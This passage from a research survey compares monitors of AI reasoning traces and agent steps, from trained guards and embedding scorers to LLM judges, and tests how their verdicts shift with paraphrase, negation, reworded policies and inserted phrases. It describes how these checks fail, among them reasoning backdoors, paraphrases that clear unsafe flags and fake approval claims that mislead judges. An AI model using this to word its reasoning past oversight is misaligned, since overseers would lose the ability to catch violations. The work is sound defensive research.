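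The probe leads on F1 but not on the area under the precision-recall curve, which Chan and colleagues also report and which summarises performance over all thresholds. For a reasoning model built on Llama, the paragraph-level harmfulness classifier scored 61.1 and the probe 54.2. For one built on Qwen, the two were about level. A better choice of threshold might therefore close some of the gap in F1. The experiments cover only one behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

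### Small models trained on reasoning traces

Text monitors do much better when the label describes the trace itself. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified traces by whether they contained harmful content, regardless of the final answer. Three researchers labelled each of about 2,200 test traces as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and the last two labels count as unsafe in the main results. The team trained its three-billion-parameter guard on about 7,000 traces, as described above.

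The guard's main result is an F1 of 91.8% on traces from open-weight models, 15.8 points above GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was using a prompt written for a different guard, LlamaGuard-3. With the prompt that Li and colleagues wrote for this task, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 87.8% and the gap shrank to 4 points, so most of the trained guard's apparent advantage came from the prompt GPT-4o was given.

| Monitor | Open-weight models' traces | Commercial models' traces | Commercial, BeaverTails requests | Commercial, JailbreakBench requests |
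|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield, 3B | 91.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, LlamaGuard-3 prompt | 76.0 | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o, task-specific prompt | 87.8 | 80.2 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, task-specific prompt | 89.0 | 82.5 | 75.4 | 79.5 |
| LlamaGuard-4, 12B | 56.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 16.2 |

A longer, more specific prompt doesn't help every judge. Gemma-3-27B's score on the open-weight traces fell from 81.6% to 73.7% with the task-specific prompt. A poor result from one prompt on one judge is therefore weak evidence about LLM judges in general.

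LlamaGuard-4 is also a fine-tuned guard, and it is four times the size of the 3B ReasoningShield, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain ReasoningShield's score. The kind of text in the training data seems to matter more. In a pilot study, Li and colleagues ran six existing moderation tools on the answers and traces of three commercial models, and every tool did worse on the traces. LlamaGuard-4, for instance, scored 44.7% on Grok-3's answers and 29.3% on its traces.

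A comparison with GuardReasoner supports the same conclusion, using models that differ less. GuardReasoner-3B starts from the same Llama model as ReasoningShield-3B and has the same two training stages, but it is trained on requests and answers. It averaged 80.0% on the test traces, against 89.6% for ReasoningShield. The eight-billion-parameter GuardReasoner reached only 80.6%, so extra size closed little of the gap. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of harm, since GuardReasoner ran with its own instructions.

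Li and colleagues also split 200 traces into 100-token windows and ran the existing guards on each window, counting a trace as unsafe if the guard flagged any of its windows. LlamaGuard-4's F1 rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. ReasoningShield scored 92.5% on the same traces in a single pass.

This effect is much larger than the one Chan and colleagues found with paragraphs, probably because the labels differ. In *ReasoningShield*, one harmful passage makes the whole trace harmful, so flagging a trace for any harmful window matches the definition of the label. A harmful passage is weaker evidence of whether the model will eventually refuse, which is what Chan and colleagues' labels record. The traces in *ReasoningShield* also run to 3,000 tokens or more, so a guard that reads a whole trace at once is more likely to overlook a harmful passage.

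None of these scores measures whether the monitor found the right step. To test this, human reviewers checked the written analyses for 120 risky traces and 80 safe ones. ReasoningShield pointed to a passage that supported the correct verdict in 89.2% of the risky traces, compared with 62.5% for a prompted Qwen2.5-32B and 54.2% for the Llama model before training. It never flagged a harmless passage in the 80 safe traces. This result probably overstates its accuracy, because elsewhere Li and colleagues report that it labels only 89.6% of safe traces correctly.

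### A test with a label for every step

*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to step-level monitoring. It studies reasoning backdoors, in which an attacker makes a model write a plausible chain of reasoning that contains a corrupted step. In one example, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva. The trace sets up the right equation but then adds 125 instead of subtracting it, which gives Minerva 938 stamps. The step that adds the numbers is unsupported, and so is the arithmetic that follows from it, even though that arithmetic is correct.

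Guo and colleagues trained guards of four sizes to label every step as supported or unsupported and then give a verdict on the whole trace. The test set had 4,100 examples covering three families of attack as well as honest reasoning. They report an F1 for finding unsupported steps and a much stricter F1 for the verdict, which counts a verdict as correct only if every step label in the trace is also correct. These are averages over the three families of attack, in per cent:

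| Monitor | F1 on steps | Strict F1 on traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, basic prompt | 56.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, basic prompt | 76.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, structured prompt | 85.7 | 66.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, structured prompt | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 97.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained | 97.7 | 96.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, prompted | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The paper emphasises that a trained 4B model beats an untrained 20B model, 93.5% to 38.2%. This is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because the untrained 4B model also beat the untrained 20B model on the strict measure, although the 20B model was considerably better at finding bad steps. The strict measure counts a trace as correct only if every step is labelled correctly. If a monitor labels each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven steps of a trace right only 48% of the time. At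 98% per step, the figure is 87%.

The structured prompt, which has the model examine the reasoning step by step, doubled the 20B model's strict score without training. Training then added about 18 points. Training probably helps small models a lot, but for larger models a good prompt probably achieves much of the same improvement.

GPT-5.6-Terra, a much more capable model released in 2026, beat every trained guard when given only instructions. Guo and colleagues treat it as an upper bound and argue for small guards on other grounds, such as privacy and delay. Its near-perfect score may be slightly inflated, since they used the same model to write traces in at least one experiment, and a model may be better at checking reasoning in its own style. Even so, the result suggests that comparisons with older judges are not enough to conclude that small trained guards detect more than language-model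 judges.

TraceGuard checks logic, which only partly overlaps with an agent's values. A guard of this kind could flag a false claim that the user had approved a change, because nothing in the conversation supports it. Step B makes no false claim, so flagging it would depend on the guard having the rule in its input and being trained to classify a breach of it as a logical fault.

### How much of the advantage comes from familiar data

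Small trained guards do best on text like their training data. Four of the eight reasoning models in the *ReasoningShield* test, the open-weight ones, also generated its training traces. Two of the test's main sources of requests, AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench, also supplied training requests, although the researchers removed duplicates.

With familiar reasoning models, the guard scored only slightly lower on new requests. It scored 94.5% and 94.0% on the two familiar request sources and 90.4% and 92.3% on two new ones, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. When the reasoning models were also new, its scores on BeaverTails and JailbreakBench fell to 64.6% and 76.2%. In that setting, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both with the task-specific prompt, outscored it by 1 to 11 points.

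Qwen2.5-72B was one of the three models that labelled the guard's training data. The guard did better than Qwen2.5-72B on familiar traces but worse on unfamiliar ones. A company that trains a guard on one agent and later switches to another should expect a similar result, and would have to test the guard again before relying on it.

Guo and colleagues kept their training and test examples separate, but both sets contain the same families of attack. Their additional experiments changed one thing at a time:

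- A new kind of attack made little difference. They trained Qwen3-4B on honest traces and one attack family only, and its strict F1 on the two unseen families was within 1.3 points of the fully trained version.
- A new subject could make an enormous difference. With training on commonsense questions alone, the same model lost 7 points on arithmetic and 48 on symbolic problems.
- A new author of the traces had a moderate effect. A guard trained only on traces by GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5% on that model's traces and 72.4% on those of Qwen-Plus, which it had never seen. Replacing half the training traces with DeepSeek's raised the second figure to 76.4%.

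These results suggest collecting steps for training from every kind of work the agent does, and from more than one agent. A guard trained on a coding agent's violations may be of little use for an agent that handles refunds, even if both agents break the same rule about approval.

The guards' false alarms would also be a serious problem if violations were rare. The trained Qwen3-4B guard had a false-positive rate of 7.0%, and ReasoningShield wrongly flagged about 10% of safe traces. If 1 trace in 1,000 were bad, either guard's precision would be about 1%, even with perfect recall. ReasoningShield's permissive mode, which flags only clearly harmful text, raised precision from 83.0% to 96.4% on a set of ordinary model answers but reduced recall from 88.0% to 72.0%.

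### Encoders on ordinary classification tasks

Encoders are often the best choice for simpler labels, although the one in the experiments by Chan and colleagues performed very poorly. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on four standard English text datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts for these two models contained either instructions alone or a few examples as well. The F1 scores are averages over the classes in each dataset.

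| Set | Label | Training examples | Best encoder | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is a short phrase positive or negative? | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| AG News | Which of 4 topics is a news item about? | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| DBPedia | Which of 14 categories does an entry belong to? | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

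The encoders were also cheaper to run, at an estimated $5 to $33 per million texts compared with $192 to $2,702 for the prompted models.

The text in these tasks nearly always shows which label applies. Words such as "midfielder" and "quarterly profits" indicate a news item's topic without the need for any other document. The labels are also fixed, so the encoder can learn from thousands of examples how the dataset assigns them. A story about a technology company's earnings, for instance, could reasonably count as business or technology. The encoder has been trained on the labels of similar stories, while a prompted model has little more than the topic names. Adding a few examples to the prompt didn't make up for this. On AG News, it raised GPT-4o's F1 by 1.7 points and lowered Claude's by 0.8.

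IMDB is the exception, and its reviews are longer than SST-2's phrases. A reviewer may praise the acting for three paragraphs and still dislike the film, so the classifier has to weigh the whole text. That may be why the prompted models did better on it. However, all four datasets are old and public, so the prompted models could have seen parts of them in training.

Some monitoring tasks resemble AG News. An encoder could probably learn to spot steps in which an agent mentions a password or plans to delete a file. The approval rule is different because the verdict depends on the conversation as well as the step.

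Violations are also hard to collect in these numbers. If 1 step in 1,000 is a violation, a developer would have to search about 12.5 million steps to fill half of a training set the size of IMDB's. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues avoided this search by provoking or constructing the bad traces. They also started from generative models that already had broad language knowledge, and needed only several thousand examples. Constructed violations are a sensible start, but they may be more obvious than those an agent produces by itself.

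### When monitors disagree about what counts

All of these scores treat the labels as correct. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined what happens when nobody has settled the labels. He took 10,276 traces in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answer to match a misleading hint, and asked whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Three classifiers read the same traces:

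- a search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%;
- a pipeline that ran the same search and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%;
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone as an LLM judge, found one in 69.7%.

The study involved no human participants, and Young doesn't claim that any of the three is right. The word-search figure is the least reliable, because his results for separate types of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the 74.4% he reports. The comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet has no such inconsistency.

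The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone such as a professor favours a particular answer. The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet in 53.9%. Of the 2,034 cases, 883 were flagged only by the pipeline and two only by Sonnet, a split too lopsided to be random error. The word search at the start of the pipeline accepts any mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. For example, a trace that says "the professor suggested B, but I'll work it out myself" and then arrives at B mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason for the answer.

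Two monitors can also have similar overall rates but disagree on many individual traces. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the pipeline's rate was 80.6% and Sonnet's was 77.7%, but they gave different verdicts on 543 of 2,829 traces (19%). The rates were close because disagreements in one direction mostly cancelled those in the other.

Cohen's kappa is a better summary because it corrects for agreement by chance:

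κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate that two independent classifiers would reach if each said "yes" as often as these do. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On sycophancy hints, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of traces. Chance alone would give 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or 53.7%, so kappa is only 0.06. On the grader hints it was 0.42.

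The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The faithfulness range given earlier for these models, 39.7% to 89.9%, matches Sonnet's verdicts. Under the pipeline, it would be 37.1% to 98.9%.

The same ambiguity affects monitors of values. Suppose the database agent writes, "The user hasn't approved the change. Updating the record would fix the error." One developer might count this as a violation because the agent is considering a forbidden action. Another might count a violation only once the agent commits to the action, which is the rule in the judge prompt by Wang and colleagues. The same monitor would have different recall and precision under the two definitions.

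Fine-tuning can conceal this problem. An encoder trained on GPT-5.2's labels, like the one built by Wei and colleagues, learns to draw the boundary where GPT-5.2 does, and its F1 against more GPT-5.2 labels measures only how well it learned this. Human labels are better evidence, but they also have limits. The three annotators for *ReasoningShield* agreed well (a multi-rater kappa of 0.75), but Li and colleagues dropped any trace on which all three chose different labels, and a deployed monitor would have to classify such ambiguous cases.

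### The missing comparison with embedding scores

None of these five studies includes an embedding scorer, and none tests an agent's steps against its stated values. Li and colleagues explicitly leave out tool misuse and the pursuit of wrong goals. Sarkar compared an embedding score with an LLM judge, but on financial promotions. Hossain and colleagues compared their monitor with GPT-4o on planned tool calls. The expectation that embedding scorers would do worst on an agent's reasoning is therefore based mainly on how they work and on results from other kinds of text.

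A direct test would give all the monitors the same steps, conversation history and written rules, with labels from people who had agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. It should compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1 on a balanced set. This would take a lot of labelled text, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 acceptable steps would produce only about ten false alarms, too few to reliably distinguish a good monitor from one with twice the false-positive rate.

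## Tests that change the wording

Researchers can find out what a monitor responds to by editing its input in a known way. The verdict should change when an edit reverses the meaning and stay the same when it changes only the wording. A monitor has to pass both tests, because one that never flags anything would still pass the second.

These experiments include embedding scorers, which the head-to-head comparisons left out. Few of them use an agent's reasoning as the text, so most conclusions about reasoning steps have to be inferred from results on other kinds of text.

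### Reversals and restatements under cosine similarity

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but a faithful restatement can replace nearly all of its words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit that Scott Frias published in August 2026, measures word overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal scored about 0.72 against the original, and a full restatement scored about 0.06.

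The database agent's steps follow the same pattern. Step A ("The user has approved the change, so I will update the record") and step B ("The user has not approved the change, but I will update the record") share 9 of their 12 distinct words, an index of 0.75. "They said yes, so I'm going ahead with the edit" means much the same as step A, but the two share only 2 of 18 distinct words, an index of 0.11. A score that mostly tracks shared words would rate step A as more similar to step B, the violation, than to its own paraphrase.

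In a test set of natural reversals and restatements, wording and meaning vary together, so the results can't show which of them an encoder responds to. Frias therefore built 80 pairs in a 2×2 design that crosses the decision (same or opposite) with the wording (close or distant). These illustrative variants apply it to the rule "never change a production record without the user's approval":

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
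|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Never alter a production record without the user's approval" | "Ask for permission before editing anything in the live database" |
| Opposite decision | "Always change a production record without the user's approval" | "Edit the live database whenever you like, with no need to ask" |

Each of the 20 original texts had a variant in all four cells. Half of the originals tested whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other half tested whether a rewrite preserved a constraint. Frias ran nine encoder configurations on both tasks.

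All nine configurations separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. When the amount of shared wording was held constant, they separated the same decision from the opposite one with an AUROC of 0.440 to 0.815. In this second test, the configuration from a production system scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is about chance.

Frias then kept only the close reversals and the distant restatements, which are the pairs that resemble natural writing. AUROC fell to 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task and never exceeded 0.040. Almost every reversal therefore scored as more similar to the original than any faithful restatement did.

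Some encoders do detect reversals. When complete reversals and paraphrases shared the same amount of wording with the original, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated them with an AUROC of 0.79–0.90. The samples were small, and the confidence interval for the best result ran from 0.73 to 1.00. A deployed monitor also can't control how much wording its inputs share.

A fixed threshold loses much of this ability. The best threshold for closely worded pairs differed from the best one for distant pairs by a median of 0.26 in cosine similarity. Frias tested five thresholds taken from existing software and vendor advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, on all nine configurations and both tasks. He measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad pairs caught and the share of acceptable pairs passed. Chance is 0.5, and the median result was 0.525, with a maximum of 0.700.

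The production system's drift guard did worse still. At its threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.60, it flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, all of which scored above 0.83. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and it scored 0.96. The guard also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites. A higher threshold would have helped little, because no threshold gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose it on the test data.

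The guard did worse on weakened requirements and changed quantities than on negation. Its AUROC for negated instructions was about 0.44, slightly below chance. For edits that weakened "must" to "should", it was 0.000 on one set of texts and 0.125 on the other, and for changed quantities it was 0.160 and 0.067. These two kinds of edit nearly always left the text closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. An embedding scorer would probably also miss an agent's shift from "I must get approval" to "I should get approval".

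### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias reports three attempts at repair. He tested them on the texts already used to study the guard and on a second set, which came from a separate writing session with no access to the first set or the code. Chance is 0.5 for all of these scores:

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders | 0.485 | 0.433 |
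| Combine cosine similarity with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use a natural-language inference model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A natural-language inference model predicts whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. That seems much closer to the guard's task, but the model's performance also fell to about chance on the second set. That set had only ten faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.71 does not rule out some real ability.

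The word-overlap repair seemed to work on the first set but failed on the second, because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the two. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index of 0.11–0.50 with their originals in the first set and 0.06–0.79 in the second.

Retraining the encoder is another option. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes a general-purpose encoder on examples of negation and hedging, using a loss that moves the embeddings of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. Weakening "must" to "should" is a kind of hedging, so this training targets one of the guard's worst failures. Frias mentioned the approach but did not test it.

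The audit has only ten pairs per cell for each task, one annotator and one deployed system. A single language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or clinical work. The general finding, that these scores track wording far more than meaning, fits how cosine similarity works and is probably reliable. The figures for particular encoders are much less reliable. Sarkar tested models from the two strongest families on financial promotions and got AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.18 for BGE and 0.17 and 0.20 for mxbai. Sarkar's score compares each promotion with sets of examples instead of one closely matched text, which may explain part of the difference.

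### Paraphrases and fine-tuned monitors

Training on labelled examples doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open-weight guard models that rate a chatbot's answers for safety. They had a language model paraphrase each answer and counted a flip if at least one paraphrase moved the guard's score across 0.5. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, perhaps because the second refusal contains the word "unsafe".

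Depending on the guard, paraphrasing flipped the ratings of 36–75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe, but less than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. Paraphrasing therefore removes flags more easily than it creates them, which is more dangerous for a monitor than the reverse.

The exact rates are uncertain. One four-billion-parameter model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some paraphrases may have changed it. Round rates such as 50.00%, 60.00% and 75.00% also suggest that few answers fell into the confidently unsafe group.

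Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of an answer the same target score. Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target made flips rarer but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark, because the training pushed scores towards "safe". A target that usually leans towards the less safe scores worked better. It cut the larger Granite guard's average flip rate from 28% to 9% and raised its accuracy by two points.

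This improvement only partly carried over to styles absent from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. The larger Llama and Granite guards changed their verdicts less often on answers they had rated unsafe, but more often on answers they had rated safe. For Granite, the rate of changed verdicts on safe-rated answers rose from 19% to 27%.

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the only wording test on actual reasoning traces. OwlSight is a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter monitor that receives a written description of the behaviour to look for, the task and the whole trace. In one experiment, the researchers had it score the same trace with a description that applied and with one that didn't. The correct description scored higher in 94–100% of pairs, and small rewordings of the descriptions changed that share by at most 3 percentage points.

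However, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. On sabotage traces, the average score was 1.00 with the correct description and 0.83 with the wrong one, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably flag most of them under either description.

Yan and colleagues also rewrote the traces. They scored performance from 0 to 100 by multiplying recall by the share of negative cases the monitor left unflagged.

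| Description given to OwlSight | Original traces | Shortened traces | Traces with weaker cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, such as the leak of a particular email address | 69.6 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Broad, such as a privacy leak | 66.8 | 60.8 | 56.4 |

The largest drop in score, from 66.8 to 56.4, is moderate. It would mean going from about 82% correct to 75% if the monitor did equally well on positive and negative cases. But the drop came from rewrites that were meant to keep the meaning, and an agent trained against a monitor might change its reasoning much more. The team that built OwlSight ran the tests itself and scored whole traces, not individual steps.

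### Rewording the rules given to an LLM judge

The wording of the policy, as well as the wording of the step, can affect an LLM judge's verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five judges the same records of agents' behaviour under differently worded policies. Three annotators checked that each equivalent rewrite kept the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and risk threshold.

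A judge can also change its verdict when given the same prompt twice, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Weng and colleagues measured this rerun noise and subtracted it from the rate at which verdicts flipped under equivalent rewrites. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Judge | Flips between identical reruns | Extra flips under equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
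|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The judges use the content of the policy. Of the 516 verdicts that changed from the strict version to the lenient one, only one went from safe to unsafe. The most disruptive rewrite that kept the policy's meaning moved exceptions from the middle to a section at the start, which flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond rerun noise. Real changes of policy flipped far more, 32–71%, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

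The remaining sensitivity could still matter if violations are rare. A monitor may then need a false-positive rate near 0.1%, and an extra 3.5% of verdicts flipping could push it well above that. The flip rate would probably be lower on ordinary steps, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases. Gemini's flip rate of 7.6% may be too low, because the model often returned malformed output after a rewrite. Counting those failures as flips raises the rate to 26.6%.

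GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, flipped its verdict no more often under equivalent rewrites than when given the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its flips were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. Those flips are probably noise too, since the rewrites produced no more flips than reruns did. The result is encouraging, but one strong judge is not enough to establish that greater capability solves the problem.

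### Negation in a judge's rules

Some ways of phrasing a rule are harder for judges than others. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for counsellors in support conversations. Each rule had two pairs of equivalent versions. One pair had an affirmative and a negated version, and the other had a version with a condition and a version with an exception. Six low-cost judges applied the rules, written in Korean and English, to Korean conversations.

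The judges gave different verdicts under equivalent rules in 11–15% of cases. On a set of short constructed conversations with Korean rules, the rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. These rates include rerun noise, which Han and Kim measured but did not subtract. Claude Opus 5.5, which they ran separately with reasoning on, changed its verdict between affirmative and negated rules in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English.

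In one case, the negated rule was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but it applied the rule backwards and returned "violated". A reviewer who read only the explanation would not notice the error.

The database rule has the same "never ... without" structure. A developer could reword it as "get the user's approval before changing a production record" and check whether the verdicts agree. Han and Kim recommend affirmative wording for Korean rules. It may also help in English, though they found a smaller problem there. They had no human labels, so they could measure only consistency. Claude drafted all the materials, which may have favoured the Claude judges.

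Smaller and older judges can miss even a complete change in meaning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B to judge medical answers against written criteria. When they paired an answer meant to satisfy a criterion with one meant to violate it, the judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. These rates may overstate the judge's failures, because another small model wrote the edits and some may not have reversed the meaning.

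Recent models still have some trouble with negation in tasks other than judging. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the models repeated the answer to the same question without "not" in 37–71% of cases. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-weight models effectively endorsed an action 80% of the time when the prompt said people should not do it, much more often than commercial models did. Neither test involves comparing a step with a policy, so the results are a reason to test judges on negation but don't predict how often a judge would misread step B.

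### Inserted phrases

Judges can also give too much weight to phrases that merely accompany good behaviour. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to otherwise unchanged text and asked 11 judges which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the apologetic version. When the judges compared answers from two different models, an apology in one model's answers shifted the results by up to 15 percentage points. The effect varied a lot between judges, all of which are now old. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, while Command R preferred the version without the apology.

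Sarkar's Principle-Bench tests more relevant phrases, those that appear to satisfy the rule. It contains two UK principles and 168 promotions for cryptoassets. One principle requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" for retail customers. A language model wrote each promotion to match a target verdict, which served as its label.

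On the original promotions, a 120-billion-parameter judge had an accuracy of 0.96 on the fairness principle and 0.74 on the Consumer Duty. All three embedding scorers had an accuracy of 0.50 on both. Sarkar then took phrases from the examples for the opposite verdict and inserted them into 28 promotions, intending to leave the correct verdict unchanged. For instance, a non-compliant promotion received phrases from the compliant examples.

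The judge's accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while its accuracy on the fairness principle stayed at 0.92. There were only 28 altered promotions, so 0.27 and 0.92 probably correspond to 4 correct out of 15 and 12 out of 13. The difference between the principles is large enough to take seriously, but the individual rates are imprecise.

Sarkar suggests that the type of phrase explains the difference. The Consumer Duty phrases included factual claims, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", while those for the fairness principle were general praise, such as "presents a fair picture". A judge can check such praise against the rest of the promotion, but it can't tell from the promotion alone whether the client could afford the loss.

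The test may also be unusually difficult for the judge, because the judge's prompt included the full set of examples from which Sarkar took the inserted phrases. The prompt therefore presented those phrases as signs of compliance. A judge prompted with only the written principle might have given them less weight.

Sarkar ran a second judge, Kimi-K2.6, to check whether the problem lay in the test set. On the altered Consumer Duty promotions, the two judges agreed little more than expected by chance (kappa 0.16). Sarkar treats this as evidence that the weakness is in the model and not the texts. The low agreement shows that the phrases affected the two judges differently, but it doesn't show that Kimi-K2.6 was right more often. The judges already disagreed about the Consumer Duty principle on the original promotions, where kappa was only 0.49.

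### Robustness without detection

The embedding scorers seem to do better than the judge on the altered Consumer Duty promotions, with an accuracy of 0.67. Sarkar attributes this to their inability to process the phrases as evidence, and the results on the original promotions support that explanation. On the originals, each scorer had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, which is what a monitor would get by calling every promotion compliant when half of them are.

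If a monitor always returns the same verdict, inserting a phrase can't change it. The monitor's accuracy is simply the share of cases with that label, so it would be 0.67 on any set where two-thirds have it. The embedding scorers' apparent robustness is therefore not a merit. The drift guard in Frias's audit was also stable but useless, since it passed every faithful rewrite and every reversal.

A second monitor helps only if it detects some of the violations that the first one misses. An embedding scorer that performs at chance on unaltered text would mostly add random flags, even though the phrases that mislead the judge don't affect the scorer.

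Principle-Bench also includes a cascade, in which a monitor that uses little compute scores every case and passes uncertain ones to a monitor that uses more. The first stage counted words and phrases associated with each verdict. Cases it scored between 0.4 and 0.6 went to the 120-billion-parameter judge, and the first stage's verdict stood for the rest. The cascade sent 89% of the original promotions to the judge and had an accuracy of 0.94 on the fairness principle, close to the judge's 0.96.

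The cascade got every case wrong on the altered promotions for that principle, although the judge alone scored 0.92. The first stage counted the inserted phrases, which pushed its scores outside the uncertain range, so the judge never received the cases. A first stage that can approve a step on its own therefore needs a separate test for confident mistakes. Sending a random sample of its approvals to the judge would help find them.

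### Applying the tests to reasoning steps

The database agent could write either kind of phrase in its own reasoning. "I always act responsibly" resembles the general praise in the fairness test, and "The user has approved the change" resembles the factual claims in the Consumer Duty test. If the pattern carries over, the claim about approval is more likely to mislead a judge, at least one that can't check the conversation. Sarkar's promotions came with no record to check claims against, so the test didn't measure how much one would help.

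The difficulty Frias found with reversals probably carries over to any embedding scorer that compares a step with a reference text, because negation is worded the same way in reasoning as in instructions. The size of the effect is unknown. An agent's step may contain several sentences, and one "not" would then be an even smaller part of the text.

Wording could matter more or less when judges and classifiers score single steps instead of whole traces. A whole trace may mention the violation several times, so misreading one sentence does less harm, but it also contains more irrelevant text that could sway the verdict. Weng and colleagues list step-level judging among the settings they haven't tested.

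A developer could test a monitor of any type by altering steps whose correct verdict is known. For step B, the edits might be:

| Edit | New text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The user has not approved the change, but I will update the record." | Violation |
| Reword the step | "Nobody has signed off on this yet. I'm editing the entry anyway." | Violation |
| Reverse the fact | "The user has approved the change, so I will update the record." | Acceptable if the conversation confirms it |
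| Add general praise | "I always act responsibly. The user has not approved the change, but I will update the record." | Violation |
| Reword the rule, keep the step | "Get the user's approval before changing a production record." | Violation |

The developer should also run the monitor on each unaltered step several times to measure how often its verdict changes between runs, and have someone who did not build the monitor write some of the edits. The test also needs a fair number of steps, because a monitor that keeps its verdict on all of 100 independently reworded steps could still have a true flip rate of about 3%.

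## Tests with known faulty steps

A monitor can flag a bad run without a valid reason, or flag it correctly but identify the wrong step. Researchers can check for both problems if they know where the fault is, usually because they inserted it. Most of these tests use procedural violations or logical errors, but a monitor of stated values also has to detect whether something is wrong and locate it.

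### Faults injected into correct runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. The agent is a script that always follows this procedure. A second program makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so the faulty step is known exactly without human annotators. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

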